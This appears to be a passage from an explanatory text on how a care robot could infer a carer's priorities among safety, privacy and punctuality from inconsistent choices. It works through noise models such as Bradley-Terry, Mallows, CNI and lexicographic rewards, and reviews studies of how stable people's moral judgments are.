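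β can also depend on how the person gives feedback. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people for five demonstrations and five comparisons of routes for each of five rewards. The controls for demonstrations were slippery, while the comparisons were easy. Estimating a separate β for demonstrations led to better inferences than the default, but it made little difference for comparisons because people answered those almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are few, and the researchers told them which reward to pursue, which nobody can do with a carer's own priorities.

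In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were very consistent but less informative when people were erratic, so the choice of which to request matters. A person giving a demonstration can choose among many courses of action, most of which may reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison can limit the choice to two revealing ones.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the task its own β. It uses the same reward throughout, but one set of β values for ordinary demonstrations and another for those in which the robot has directed the person's attention to features they had neglected. Each reward weight appears only multiplied by its β, so ordinary demonstrations alone don't show whether the carer considers a norm unimportant or tends to overlook it. If he is late with the medicine less often after the robot reminds him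 that it is due, he was probably overlooking it.

Hurry may also change how far ahead a person thinks, and a lower β would misdescribe that change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) infers both a reward and a planning depth that varies from state to state within one person. It reports that this approach imitates people more faithfully and that the inferred depths are associated with individual traits. If a carer weighs the risk of a fall when calm but forgets it when rushed, a reduced planning depth would describe the change better than more random choice would.

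### A preset φ

In the Mallows model, changing the assumed noise level can change the best-fitting ordering even if the carer has not changed. A third carer has faced each conflict 21 times. He kept S over P 18 times, P over T 14 times and T over S 13 times, so his majority choices form a cycle. Suppose the robot assumes that he ranks all three norms afresh each time, and fixes the noise parameter φ in advance. The most probable reference ordering is then S-P-T if φ is above about 0.29 and S-T-P if it is below.

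With S-P-T as the reference, 10 choices go against the order of neighbouring norms and 13 go against the order of the outer pair, S and T. With S-T-P as the reference, 27 go against the order of neighbours and 3 go against the order of the outer pair, S and P. The log-likelihood of S-P-T minus that of S-T-P is therefore $17a-10b$, where $a$ is the log odds of keeping two neighbours in their reference order and $b$ is the log odds for the outer pair. The ratio $b/a$ is close to 5/3 when φ is near 1 and approaches 2 as φ falls to zero. The two orderings tie when $b/a$ is 1.7, which happens at φ = 0.29.

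Bradley-Terry gives S-T-P for the same record, since S won 26 conflicts, T won 20 and P won 17. If the robot estimates φ instead of presetting it, it gets a φ of about 0.76 and the ordering S-P-T. But the record is only 1.09 times as probable under that ordering as under S-T-P with the φ that fits S-T-P best, so the choices barely favor S-P-T.

A preset φ can hide this uncertainty. At φ = 0.1, the record is 3.7 times as probable under S-T-P as under S-P-T. With ten times as many occasions and the same shares of each choice, the factor would be about half a million. That confidence depends entirely on assuming that the carer nearly always follows one ordering, which his choices plainly contradict. Even the best Mallows fit has a log-likelihood of −42.73, close to the −43.67 for tossing a coin and well below the −35.93 for a model with three separate probabilities.

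No distribution over complete orderings could produce these shares in the long run. Any single ordering agrees with at most two of the three choices S over P, P over T and T over S, so their long-run rates can sum to at most 2. The carer's shares sum to 45/21 = 2.14. With 21 occasions per conflict, the excess could easily be chance. If it persists over more occasions, the learner should drop the assumption that he follows a complete ordering each time.

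One of these difficulties disappears if the robot sees the carer's whole ordering on each occasion, because the most probable reference is then the same for every φ. The norm that most probably comes *first* can still depend on φ. This issue goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in the eighteenth century treated votes as fallible judgments about which option is best. He argued that an option that beats every other by a majority is the most likely to be the best. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) shows that this is not strictly true and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best option. Condorcet's method for finding the most likely complete ranking, however, was correct.

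Suppose that 21 mornings reveal the ordering S-P-T ten times, P-T-S ten times and S-T-P once. S beats each of the other norms by 11 to 10. The total distances from the possible references are 21 for S-P-T, 22 for P-S-T, 23 for P-T-S and at least 40 for the rest. If all references were equally likely beforehand, the probability of each is proportional to φ raised to its total distance. S-P-T is always the most probable. But P comes first in two plausible references and S in only one, so P is the more probable top norm when

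$$\varphi^{22}+\varphi^{23}>\varphi^{21}+\varphi^{40}.$$

P is more likely than S to be the carer's top norm when φ is above about 0.62. A robot that presets φ at 0.3 gives S a 72 per cent chance of being the top norm, while presetting it at 0.8 gives P a 58 per cent chance. At the maximum likelihood estimate of about 0.57, S has a 53 per cent chance. A robot that has to know which norm comes first should add up the probabilities of all the orderings with that norm at the top, instead of taking the top norm from the single best ordering.

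### A low β and a missing norm

Every value of β depends on the learner's list of norms. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that real demonstrations are noisy and that a learner's features inevitably miss some of what the demonstrator cares about. A carer who follows a norm missing from the list can look erratic even if he is highly consistent.

Suppose the carer also tries never to handle the patient with unwashed hands, but the robot's programmer left this norm out. On 20 occasions when the patient stands up in the bathroom, the carer's hands are clean 12 times, and he goes in every time. On the other eight, his hands are unwashed because he is cooking, and he goes in only once. The robot sees 13 entries out of 20, or log odds of 0.62. For any fixed difference in weight between S and P, this implies a low β, so the robot infers that the carer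 chooses almost at random.

The robot could look for such a norm by splitting the occasions by things it can observe, such as where the carer was beforehand. Splitting them by whether he was cooking raises the log-likelihood from −12.9 to −3.0. If cooking made no difference, a division this sharp would arise in only about one in 10,000 records. The robot must allow for the number of factors it tries, because about one in 20 irrelevant factors will pass a test at the 5 per cent level.

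A tired carer would probably be inconsistent in all conflicts, whereas a missing rule about clean hands affects only those in which he may have to touch the patient. If he chooses each option about equally often in a single conflict, that could also mean that its two norms have nearly equal weight. In that case, splitting the occasions by circumstances should not produce two consistent groups.

If the robot can't observe the relevant circumstance, choices made close together may still reveal it. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a traveller who makes two left-or-right decisions on each trip, based on a context that the learner cannot see. In one version, the same context controls both decisions, so the traveller always goes left twice or right twice. The traveller would seem random to someone who saw only the totals for each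 decision. The pairs show that the second decision always matches the first, which independent noise would not produce.

A low fitted β is therefore a reason to check the list of norms before acting on the inferred weights. Adding a norm always improves the fit somewhat, so the robot should test the addition on new occasions. If the carer does care about clean hands, he should go in almost every time the patient stands up while he is not cooking, and his fitted β for those occasions should be much higher than before.

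## What people do when the same moral conflict returns

The carer's counts are invented, so we cannot tell from them whether real people reverse themselves as these models assume. A few studies have put the same moral questions to the same people more than once. They used written cases, mostly online, and nobody's life depended on the answers. A carer at a bathroom door acts in a hurry and has to live with the result, so the studies' figures are only a rough guide to what a robot would see him do.

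### Ten sessions of kidney allocation

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs were random, but six returned in every session. When they did, the patients swapped sides and their features appeared in a new order, which made the repeats harder to recognise.

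The first study described each patient by the decades of life they would gain, their child dependents, their past drinking and their serious crimes. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours after the transplant, and weight. It also showed each repeated pair twice per session, so one person could answer the same pair up to 20 times. The researchers kept only people who had answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. People who answer that many questions are probably more conscientious than most, so other people's answers may be less stable.

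*Stability* here means the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match the answer that person gave more often. The researchers designed three pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion. The table gives the results for the second study. In it, a longer life, more dependents, a longer wait, more working hours and less obesity count as advantages.

| Pair | Advantages (more popular patient first) | Split of all answers | Average stability |
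|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 4 to 1 | 99.2% to 0.8% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 4 to 0 | 99.7% to 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 3 to 0 | 99.5% to 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Hard 1 | 3 to 2 | 63.2% to 36.8% | 85.8% |
| Hard 2 | 3 to 2 | 52.9% to 47.1% | 86.4% |
| Hard 3 | 2 to 3 | 71.9% to 28.1% | 87.9% |

In the first study, stability was about 99 per cent on the easy pairs and 95, 94 and 90 per cent on the other three. Of those three, only the pair with 90 per cent stability divided opinion as planned.

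Individuals answered much more consistently than the overall split suggests. In the second hard pair, the answers divided 53 to 47. If every participant had favoured the same patient 53 per cent of the time, average stability over 20 answers would have been about 59 per cent, far below the observed 86 per cent. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who each clearly favoured one patient. A learner that pooled their answers would infer that participants were nearly indifferent, although few were.

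Stability cannot fall below 50 per cent, and someone who tossed a coin every time would average 62 per cent over ten answers and 59 per cent over 20. Someone who had a 60 per cent chance of choosing one particular patient each time would average 65 per cent over ten. For each hard pair, three or four participants had a stability below 60 per cent, which is what we would expect from people with no preference.

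### Slips and close calls

Inattention explains very few of the reversals on the hard pairs. Slips caused by inattention should be about as common in every pair. In two of the easy pairs, every difference between the patients favoured the same patient, so there was no conflict and a reversal was almost certainly a slip. Reversals made up about half a per cent of answers on those two pairs, compared with 12 to 14 per cent on the hard pairs. The second study also asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2 per cent of trials.

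People also differed from one another more than they would have if everyone had the same error rate. Between 15 and 23 of the roughly 50 participants always gave the same answer on any given hard pair. If everyone had followed their usual choice 86 per cent of the time, about 22 per cent would have given the same answer ten times out of ten, and 5 per cent 20 times out of 20. Only five participants always gave the same answer on all six repeated pairs, so some people were firm about one pair but wavered over another.

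Bradley-Terry predicts this pattern if reversals cluster where the gap in scores is small. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers, with a weight for each feature, and used the weights to compute the difference in score between the two patients in each repeated pair. On the hard pairs, stability rose with this difference (correlation 0.43). The number of features on which the patients differed mattered much less. The patients in the first easy pair differed on all five features, as did those in the three hard pairs, yet the easy pair's stability was 99 per cent.

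The correlation of 0.43 is hard to interpret, partly because the researchers scaled each person's weights to unit length, which discards differences in temperature. Suppose two people have the same scaled difference of 0.5, but their original weights had lengths of 1 and 6. Bradley-Terry then predicts that the first person makes their usual choice 62 per cent of the time and the second 95 per cent. Treating the two people's differences as equal probably lowers the correlation. The relationship remained in a further analysis that gave each participant their own baseline and slope, which partly allows for differences in temperature.

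The other problem works in the opposite direction. The weights were fitted partly to answers on the repeated pairs, and hard pairs made up a tenth of every session. If a person split evenly on a hard pair, those answers would pull the pair's fitted difference towards zero, so some of the correlation comes from the fitting itself. Fitting the weights to the random pairs alone would have avoided this.

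Models that draw a new ordering on each occasion can explain the same pattern. In one such model, a person ranks the five features anew each time and chooses by the highest-ranked feature on which the patients differ. That person would never waver when all the differences favour one patient, and would often waver when three favour one and two favour the other. To distinguish this account from Bradley-Terry, a study would need to vary only the size of a difference between the patients, for example by having one patient gain five extra years in one version and 15 in another.

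### Slower answers

Participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. On the three hard pairs, these answers took an average of 11.4, 13.7 and 12.4 seconds, compared with 10.0, 9.1 and 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. Haste therefore seems an unlikely cause of the reversals. Discarding every answer given in under nine seconds lowered average stability in the second study only from 93 to 92 per cent.

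The slower reversals may be compatible with the simple drift-diffusion model, in which one person's two possible choices in the same conflict take equally long on average. The comparison pooled all the participants, and people who find a pair of patients difficult to choose between make most of the reversals and are also slower whichever patient they choose.

Suppose half the participants choose one patient 99 per cent of the time, the other half do so 60 per cent of the time, and all are equally cautious. The model predicts that the second group takes 2.3 times as long to answer on average. In the pooled answers, reversals would then take about 1.5 times as long as other answers, even though no individual is slower when reversing. The observed ratios range from 1.1 to 1.5, which is compatible with the model. A robot with one carer could avoid mixing different people's times by comparing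 how long that carer takes to make each of the two choices in the same conflict.

### Whether the scores change between sessions

All the fits so far assume that a person's scores stay the same from one session to the next. Boerstler and colleagues examined this by training a separate model on each participant's responses from each session. They then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients (6,561 pairs in the first study and 5.76 million in the second). The table shows how often two models agreed when both were random forests, which combine many decision trees.

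| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| A fixed rule applied without error, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The last row is a control, in which the researchers answered the questions each participant had seen by applying a strict priority among the features, with no mistakes. Models trained on different sessions of these answers still differed on about 12 per cent of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine even a consistent rule. Real participants' models differed on about 20 per cent. The researchers take the difference as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. If so, no fixed set of Bradley-Terry scores describes their choices.

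The control has too little noise to establish this. Real people make noisy choices, and noise alone makes models from different sessions disagree. Suppose the carer always has a 70 per cent chance of keeping P over T, and the robot observes nine such conflicts in each of two periods. If it predicts the majority choice from each period separately, the two predictions will differ about 18 per cent of the time even though nothing about him has changed. A better control would simulate people with fixed weights whose choices are as noisy as the real participants' choices. Without that comparison, the extra disagreement could come from changing scores, noise or both.

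The small gap between the first two rows probably also understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The models of one person each used a single session, whereas the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. The models in the second row therefore had up to ten times as much data and contain much less sampling error.

The second study could have tested for drift more directly, because each repeated pair appeared twice per session. If a person's priorities change only between sessions, answers from the same session should match more often than answers from different sessions. The paper does not make this comparison, since it combines all the answers into one stability figure.

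### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to rate six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing another. Participants rated each dilemma twice, 6 to 8 days apart, on a seven-point scale. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. About half the ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint between judging that the person should act and judging that they should not. The share that crossed it ranged from 8 to 20 per cent across the dilemmas.

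A reversal rate between two tests and stability over many tests are different measures, so they cannot be compared directly. From the averages and spreads in the second kidney study, we can estimate that two answers by the same person to the same hard pair would differ roughly one time in five. Reversals were therefore somewhat more common on the hard kidney pairs than on the average sacrificial dilemma.

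A third test, after another 6 to 8 days, examined whether the changes lasted. The analysis included 241 of the original participants. The correlation between the second and third ratings was 0.74, and 12 per cent of ratings reversed. People who had changed their answer between the first two tests were more likely to change it again, and for reversals the odds were almost five times as high. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes did not generally persist, which counts against the idea that people had reconsidered and found better reasons. Only 16 per cent of participants reported that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them.

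If a person's answers reflect a fixed preference plus independent noise, and the first two differ, the third is equally likely to match either one, so half of those who reversed once should reverse back. If the first reversal was a lasting change of mind, none should. An odds ratio of five, taken at face value, implies that about a third reversed back, which would suggest a mixture of noise and lasting change. But the statistical model behind the ratio allows for some people being more changeable than others, which tends to lower the ratio, so the true share may be closer to half.

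A single reversal by the carer is therefore weak evidence that his priorities have changed, so the robot should see what he does on the next few occasions before revising its ranking.

### Values that shift together

In *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, Surdina and Sanborn (2017) looked for changes over a much shorter period. They gave psychology students the moral foundations questionnaire, which measures how much weight people place on harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The students answered it six times in one sitting of 20 to 25 minutes, using a slider so that they could not just repeat a remembered number. The analysis covered 66 students.

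The students' average scores did not change significantly after the first round, but individual answers kept fluctuating. To see whether the fluctuations had any structure beyond the imprecision of moving a slider, the researchers compared five statistical models using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for a better model. The best model had two independent sources of change, one that moved harm and fairness together and another that moved loyalty, authority and purity together. It scored 70,951, against 70,960 for a model with one source of noise for all five values.

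The evidence favours two groups of values that change separately, and the fluctuations were small compared with the differences between people. A larger model, which gave every pair of values its own correlation, scored 71,058, the worst of the five. In it, harm and fairness rose when the other three values fell, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.95, which looks like a person becoming slightly more liberal or conservative from one round to the next. But the model's correlation of 1 between harm and fairness is a sign that it had more parameters than the data could support.

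None of the five models in the carer's case has a parameter for norms that become more or less important together. Plackett-Luce comes closest, but it draws each norm's disturbance independently. Suppose safety and privacy both matter more to the carer on some mornings because he is thinking more about the patient as a person and less about the schedule. Both norms would then be more likely to outrank punctuality, while the odds of safety outranking privacy would not change.

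To check whether S and P move together, the robot could compare outcomes on mornings when T conflicts first with S and later with P. Plackett-Luce already predicts some agreement between the two outcomes, because a low draw for T makes both S and P more likely to win. More agreement than that would suggest that S and P move together. The study only indirectly supports expecting this extra agreement, since a student who moves a slider slightly towards fairness might still make the same choice in every actual conflict.

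The six rounds took less than half an hour, so the weights people reported shifted within minutes. If the carer's priorities fluctuate that quickly, a whole morning is too long to treat as a single session with a fixed order of priorities.

### Second thoughts

None of these studies asked people how they viewed their own inconsistency. If a carer regards a reversal as a mistake, the robot has reason to discount it. But if he stands by both choices, the robot may be missing a circumstance that he considers important.

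*Fallible but improvable* (2026) tested what people do when they get a chance to reconsider. Participants judged pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. Inconsistency meant answering the two cases differently, rather than answering the same question differently on two days. In the main experiment, 1,313 people judged five such pairs on a six-point scale, and 62 per cent of the paired answers were inconsistent.

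All participants then judged the cases again. One group saw the cases on separate screens as before, a second group saw each pair together, and a third also saw their earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent.

| Second round | Inconsistencies reduced | Inconsistencies fully resolved | Average fall in inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 56% | 38% | 23% |
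| Pair shown together | 68% | 52% | 38% |
| Pair together, with a prompt | 66% | 51% | 48% |

The first two columns are harder to interpret because they include only pairs that people first answered inconsistently. If those answers were partly noise, some of the inconsistencies would shrink on a second attempt even if people did not reconsider. The score in the last column covers all the pairs, including those that began consistent, so this selection effect cannot explain its fall. Showing the two cases together clearly reduced inconsistency, but the additional benefit of the prompt was not statistically significant.

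A robot could do the same by describing two of the carer's conflicting choices side by side and asking which he would make now. That might be more useful than watching him face the same conflict ten more times, but it would not settle every case. In the experiment, 30 per cent of the inconsistencies stayed the same size and 7 per cent grew. Some people recognised an inconsistency but kept it, while others reduced one they had not acknowledged.

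The robot should not rely on the carer to notice his own reversals without help. In two experiments with 814 and 1,623 participants, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025, *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*) found that people are more likely to recognise inconsistency in others' moral judgments than in their own.

### Permission to skip

Every study so far made people choose even if they were undecided, except where a rating scale had a midpoint. An undecided person might choose differently the next time. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, let people skip a dilemma when they could not decide. Their work builds on the CNI model, which the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017. In that model, a "norm" is specifically a moral prohibition on harming someone, which may conflict with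 concern for the best overall consequences.

The CNI model explains each answer in up to three steps:

1. With probability $C$, the person answers according to the consequences.
2. Otherwise, with probability $N$, the person answers according to the norm.
3. If neither happens, the person guesses, choosing inaction with probability $I$ and action with probability $1-I$.

When the consequences favour acting and the norm forbids it, the probability of acting is therefore

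$$C+(1-C)(1-N)(1-I).$$

The steps are ordered so that consequences, if they influence the person at all, always determine the answer. A person who answers differently on two days has taken a different branch. The CNIS model adds skipping as a third outcome of the guess, with probability $S$, so the overall probability of skipping is $(1-C)(1-N)S$. If $C$ and $N$ are the same in every dilemma, people should skip as often when the norm and the consequences agree as when they conflict.

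The new Conflict model adds a separate route for dilemmas in which they disagree. With probability $\textit{Con}$, the person detects the conflict. They then resolve it with probability $\textit{Res}$, and skip if they cannot. A person who resolves the conflict follows the consequences with probability

$$\frac{C}{C+N}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with $C$ and $N$ as the strengths. The Conflict model is in effect a Bradley-Terry choice inside a larger process that can also end without a decision.

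Suppose $C$ is 0.3, $N$ is 0.6 and $S$ is 0.2, and the person detects half of all conflicts and resolves 80 per cent of those. The person then skips 10 per cent of conflicting dilemmas because they detect the conflict but don't resolve it, and another 3 per cent because of guesses. When the norm and the consequences agree, only guesses lead to skips, in about 6 per cent of dilemmas.

In the first experiment, 787 people judged 12 dilemmas in each of two sessions a week apart. In one session, someone's death was the means of saving others, and in the other it was a foreseeable side effect. People skipped more often when the norm and the consequences conflicted. The CNIS model with the same $C$ and $N$ throughout could not reproduce this. Letting $C$ and $N$ vary between kinds of dilemma improved the fit, and the Conflict model fit better still. Because each dilemma changed between sessions,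 the experiment did not measure how often people reverse their judgment of the same dilemma.

The participants also judged a dispute between two fictional people who had answered in opposite ways. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer used these judgments to sort the participants into four groups. About 54 per cent sided with the prohibition on harm, 22 per cent sided with the consequences, and 10 per cent rejected harm as a means but accepted it as a side effect. The remaining 14 per cent took neither side consistently, but stood out by treating a costly act of altruism as a duty. Only the third group endorsed the distinction between means and side effects, yet it influenced the answers of all four groups. Similarly, if a robot asked the carer for his principles, the ranking he gave might leave out something his choices reveal.

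The second experiment tested whether the conflict in the model matches anything people feel. After each dilemma, 1,013 participants rated how torn they were between acting and not acting, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings were about two points higher when the norm and the consequences conflicted, and the more torn they felt, the more likely they were to skip. As predicted, the fitted probability of detecting a conflict was higher for people whose ratings rose more. Because the ratings were not used to fit the model, this gives the parameter some independent support.

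How often people skipped depended heavily on the instructions. One group read that it was better to answer than to skip, and that people skip at most 10 per cent of such dilemmas. Another read that skipping was better than answering by mistake, and that people skip at least 25 per cent. In the conflicting dilemmas, the first group skipped 2 per cent of the time and the second 13 per cent. The rate of skipping therefore depends both on how often people are undecided and on how reluctant they are to leave a question unanswered. A third experiment compared answer formats and found evidence in favour of letting people opt out when they feel conflicted.

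The carer at the bathroom door cannot skip the choice between safety and privacy. If he hesitates until the patient sits down again, the robot records that he chose privacy over safety, because she stood alone. Suppose this happens on 13 per cent of occasions and he goes in on all the others. Although he never decided in favour of privacy, a Bradley-Terry model then scores safety 1.9 above privacy, the same gap it would give for a carer who deliberately chose privacy on 13 per cent of occasions.

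## Strict priorities and several standing priorities

Every model fitted so far places the carer's norms on one scale of importance and uses one noise level, or at most one per kind of session. Some people don't match this description. One carer may hold that no number of late doses could justify leaving the patient standing alone. Another may have two settled rankings of his norms and switch between them.

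### Strict priority with lapses

Very uneven weights can approximate a strict priority, as the vacuum robot's weights of 200 for damage and 5 for interrupting people partly do. The approximation fails once the person sometimes reverses himself. If he keeps the norm weighted 200 over the norm weighted 5 in 80 per cent of conflicts, then 195β = 1.39 and β is about 0.007. With the same β, the log odds of keeping a norm weighted 5 over one weighted 1 are only 0.03, so he would keep the stronger norm 51 per cent of the time. Increasing β to 0.35 raises that rate to 80 per cent, but he would then break the norm weighted 200 less than once in $10^{29}$ conflicts with the norm weighted 5.

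Changing the weights doesn't help. For one violation of a higher norm to outweigh $n$ violations of a lower one, the higher weight must be at least $n$ times the lower weight $w$. If he keeps the higher norm 80 per cent of the time when each option breaks one norm once, $\beta w$ can be at most $1.39/(n-1)$. For $n=40$ that is 0.036, and he would choose one violation of the lower norm over two only 51 per cent of the time. If a single noise level is high enough to allow these lapses from the higher norm, it also makes his choices about lower norms nearly random.

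Graded violations would reveal the problem. The carer whose weights had a ratio of 2.4 went into the bathroom on 80 per cent of one-minute visits and 35 per cent of three-minute visits. A carer who puts safety strictly first, but lapses one time in five, would go in 80 per cent of the time however long the visit lasted. A Boltzmann learner can reproduce that constant rate only by giving privacy a weight of zero, which is inconsistent with the same carer respecting the patient's privacy 70 per cent of the time when it conflicts with giving a dose on time. About seven three-minute visits would be enough, on average, to favour the strict carer over the weighted one by 20 to 1.

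The layered scheme of Kasenberg and colleagues can represent him with S on the upper priority level and P and T on the lower one. The scheme compares the total violation cost on each level, starting from the top, and uses weights only for trade-offs between rules on the same level. Staying out of the bathroom then has a violation cost of one unit on the upper level and going in has none, so the lower level is not considered. When the patient is safely seated, the upper totals are equal and the weights of P and T determine the choice.

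Their robot follows its rules without error, but we could give each level its own inverse temperature, β. At the upper level, a β of 1.39 per unit of S produces the 80 per cent rate at every length of visit. A separate β at the lower level can produce the 70 per cent rate for P over T.

This version works only when the upper totals are often exactly equal. Kasenberg and colleagues assume an environment without chance and count whole violations, so exact ties are common there. In a real home, nearly every choice slightly alters the chance that the patient stands up alone. If waiting outside the bathroom raises that chance by one in a thousand, a strict carer without noise must go in, however much this invades the patient's privacy. With noise, the log odds are 1.39 × 0.001, so he chooses almost at random and never considers privacy. He needs a way to treat a small difference in safety as a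 tie.

### Thresholds at each level

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, supply one. Their method, LORI (for Lexicographically-Ordered Reward Inference), learns several reward functions and their order of priority from observed choices between pairs of alternatives. Each objective $i$ has a consistency parameter $\alpha_i$, which works as an inverse temperature, and a threshold $\varepsilon_i$. Let $d_i$ be the reward of alternative $x$ minus the reward of alternative $y$ on that objective. The chooser judges $x$ significantly better, significantly worse or not significantly different with probabilities

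$$B_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(d_i-\varepsilon_i)}},\qquad W_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(-d_i-\varepsilon_i)}},\qquad E_i=1-B_i-W_i.$$

The probability of judging $x$ better passes one half exactly when $d_i$ exceeds the threshold. The chooser starts with the first objective and moves to the next only after finding no significant difference, so the probability of preferring $x$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}B_i\prod_{j<i}E_j.$$

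With one objective and a threshold of zero, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. When no objective shows a significant difference, the choice is random in Hüyük and colleagues' simulations.

For the carer, the first objective is the minutes the patient does not stand alone, and the second is the minutes he stays out of the occupied bathroom. We set α to 4 per minute and the threshold to half a minute for both.

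| Patient stands for | Visit takes | Safety decides for going in | Safety decides for staying out | No significant difference in safety | Goes in overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 88.1% | 0.2% | 11.7% | 89% |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 88.1% | 0.2% | 11.7% | 88% |
| 15 seconds | 1 minute | 26.9% | 4.7% | 68.4% | 31% |

In the first row he stays out 11 per cent of the time. In over 90 per cent of these cases, the difference in safety seems to him too small to matter, so he goes on to consider privacy. He rarely stays out through misjudging which option is safer. Making the visit longer has almost no effect, because he considers privacy only on the 12 per cent of occasions when safety has not already settled the choice.

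Reversals at the same rate could also come entirely from noise at the top level. A carer with a safety threshold of zero never reaches the second objective, and an α of 2.07 makes him go in 89 per cent of the time when the patient stands for a minute. If she stands for only 15 seconds, he goes in 63 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the carer in the table. Short episodes therefore distinguish the two explanations much better than long visits.

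Thresholds also allow cycles in the majority choices, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores can produce. Hüyük and colleagues give an example in which both consistency parameters and both thresholds equal 1. Option B is 0.6 worse than option A on the first objective and 2 better on the second, and option C differs from B by the same amounts. A loss of 0.6 is below the first threshold, so the second objective tends to decide, and B tends to beat A and C tends to beat B. But C is 1.2 worse than A on the first objective, which is above the threshold, so A tends to beat C.

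They report that all three majorities exceed one half, but their formula gives 48 per cent for each of the single steps, against 42 per cent for the opposite choice and 10 per cent undecided. Splitting the undecided cases evenly gives 53, 53 and 56 per cent, so the cycle exists but is weak. A carer with this cycle would accept each small risk for the sake of privacy but refuse the sum of them.

### LORI on simulated clinicians and real livers

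In their main test, Hüyük and colleagues simulated clinicians who give or withhold chemotherapy at each of 20 steps. The clinicians aim first to keep the patient's average white blood cell count at five or above, and second to shrink the tumour. LORI learned from 1,000 noisy comparisons between courses of treatment. It predicted 92.4 per cent of new comparisons correctly, compared with 89.1 per cent for T-REX, a method that learns a single reward from the same data. The treatment policy trained on LORI's rewards beat the clinicians' policy in 71.5 per cent of comparisons. T-REX's policy did so in 65.7 per cent and the optimal policy in 75.1 per cent.

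LORI's own formula generated those comparisons, so the test shows that the method can recover a strict priority, but not whether clinicians have one. The accuracy of LORI's estimated probabilities varied widely over the five runs. In a second test, the simulated clinicians weighed the two aims on one scale. T-REX predicted 97.0 per cent of comparisons correctly and LORI 96.9 per cent, so the additional objective barely changed predictive accuracy.

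A third test had ten ordered objectives and 10,000 comparisons. The error fell sharply as the model grew from one objective to three and stopped falling at seven, because the last objectives rarely determine the choice. This is a reason to model only a carer's first few norms in order, though a rare conflict that the first six leave unsettled could still matter to the patient.

The researchers also fitted LORI to about 2.45 million comparisons implied by American liver allocations in 2019. They described each possible match by *benefit*, the extra days the patient would survive with the organ, and *need*, how soon the patient would die without it. In the fitted T-REX model, a day of need was always worth 1.6 days of benefit. In the fitted LORI model, need came first, and benefit mattered mainly when two matches differed in need by less than about 65 days. The LORI result agrees with how the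 system works: organs are offered according to how sick patients are, and clinicians may then decline an organ and wait for a better match.

Hüyük and colleagues conclude that above 65 days the needier patient is guaranteed the organ, but their formula gives that patient only an even chance of winning on need alone at 65 days. At 130 days the chance is about 71 per cent, and if the other patient would benefit far more, the remaining 29 per cent goes to that patient. The fitted priority is therefore strict only about which patient the system usually favours, and individual decisions vary considerably. The data also combine the effects of a national policy with the decisions of many clinicians, so they are weak evidence about any one person.

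LORI also has the confound between noise and strength. The researchers set both α values to 1 because any other value would only rescale the rewards and thresholds. Rescaling does not change the threshold expressed in days, just as it did not change the carer's break-even time in minutes.

### Several standing orderings in one person

A strict priority may also depend on circumstances. Hüyük and colleagues simulated clinicians who put effectiveness first for patients on one side of an age limit and mild side effects first for those on the other, and used LORI to estimate the limit. A robot can estimate when a person's priority switches in the same way if it observes the circumstance that switches it. If it can't observe that circumstance, it needs a *mixture*, which treats each occasion as a draw from one of several component models.

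With $K$ components, the probability of an ordering σ is

$$P(\sigma)=\sum_{r=1}^{K}q_r\,P_r(\sigma),$$

where $q_r$ is the probability that component $r$ is in force. Each component may be a Plackett-Luce model with its own strengths, or a Mallows model with its own reference ordering and dispersion. Statisticians usually fit mixtures to groups, with a component for each type of person. For one carer, the components are his standing ways of ranking his norms, and $q_r$ is how often he adopts each.

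A carer might rank his norms S-P-T on 60 per cent of mornings and T-P-S on the rest, and always follow that morning's ordering. Overall, he puts S over P, P over T and S over T 60 per cent of the time each. A Bradley-Terry model fits these rates as 57, 57 and 63 per cent, which suggests faint preferences or a very high temperature, even though he is never in doubt on any given morning.

With the strengths from that fit, Plackett-Luce predicts that privacy will come first on 33 per cent of mornings, but it never does. After seeing him keep S over P at eight o'clock, a robot whose model includes the two orderings can predict with certainty that he will keep P over T at nine. If both conflicts arise every morning, about five mornings of observations will, on average, favour the two orderings over independent noise by 20 to 1.

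Occasions with a single conflict would never reveal this. A second carer might use every ordering except T-P-S, each on a fifth of mornings. He has five standing orderings where the first carer has two, but he too keeps S over P, P over T and S over T exactly 60 per cent of the time, so we could not tell the two men apart by observing each conflict on separate mornings, however often we did so.

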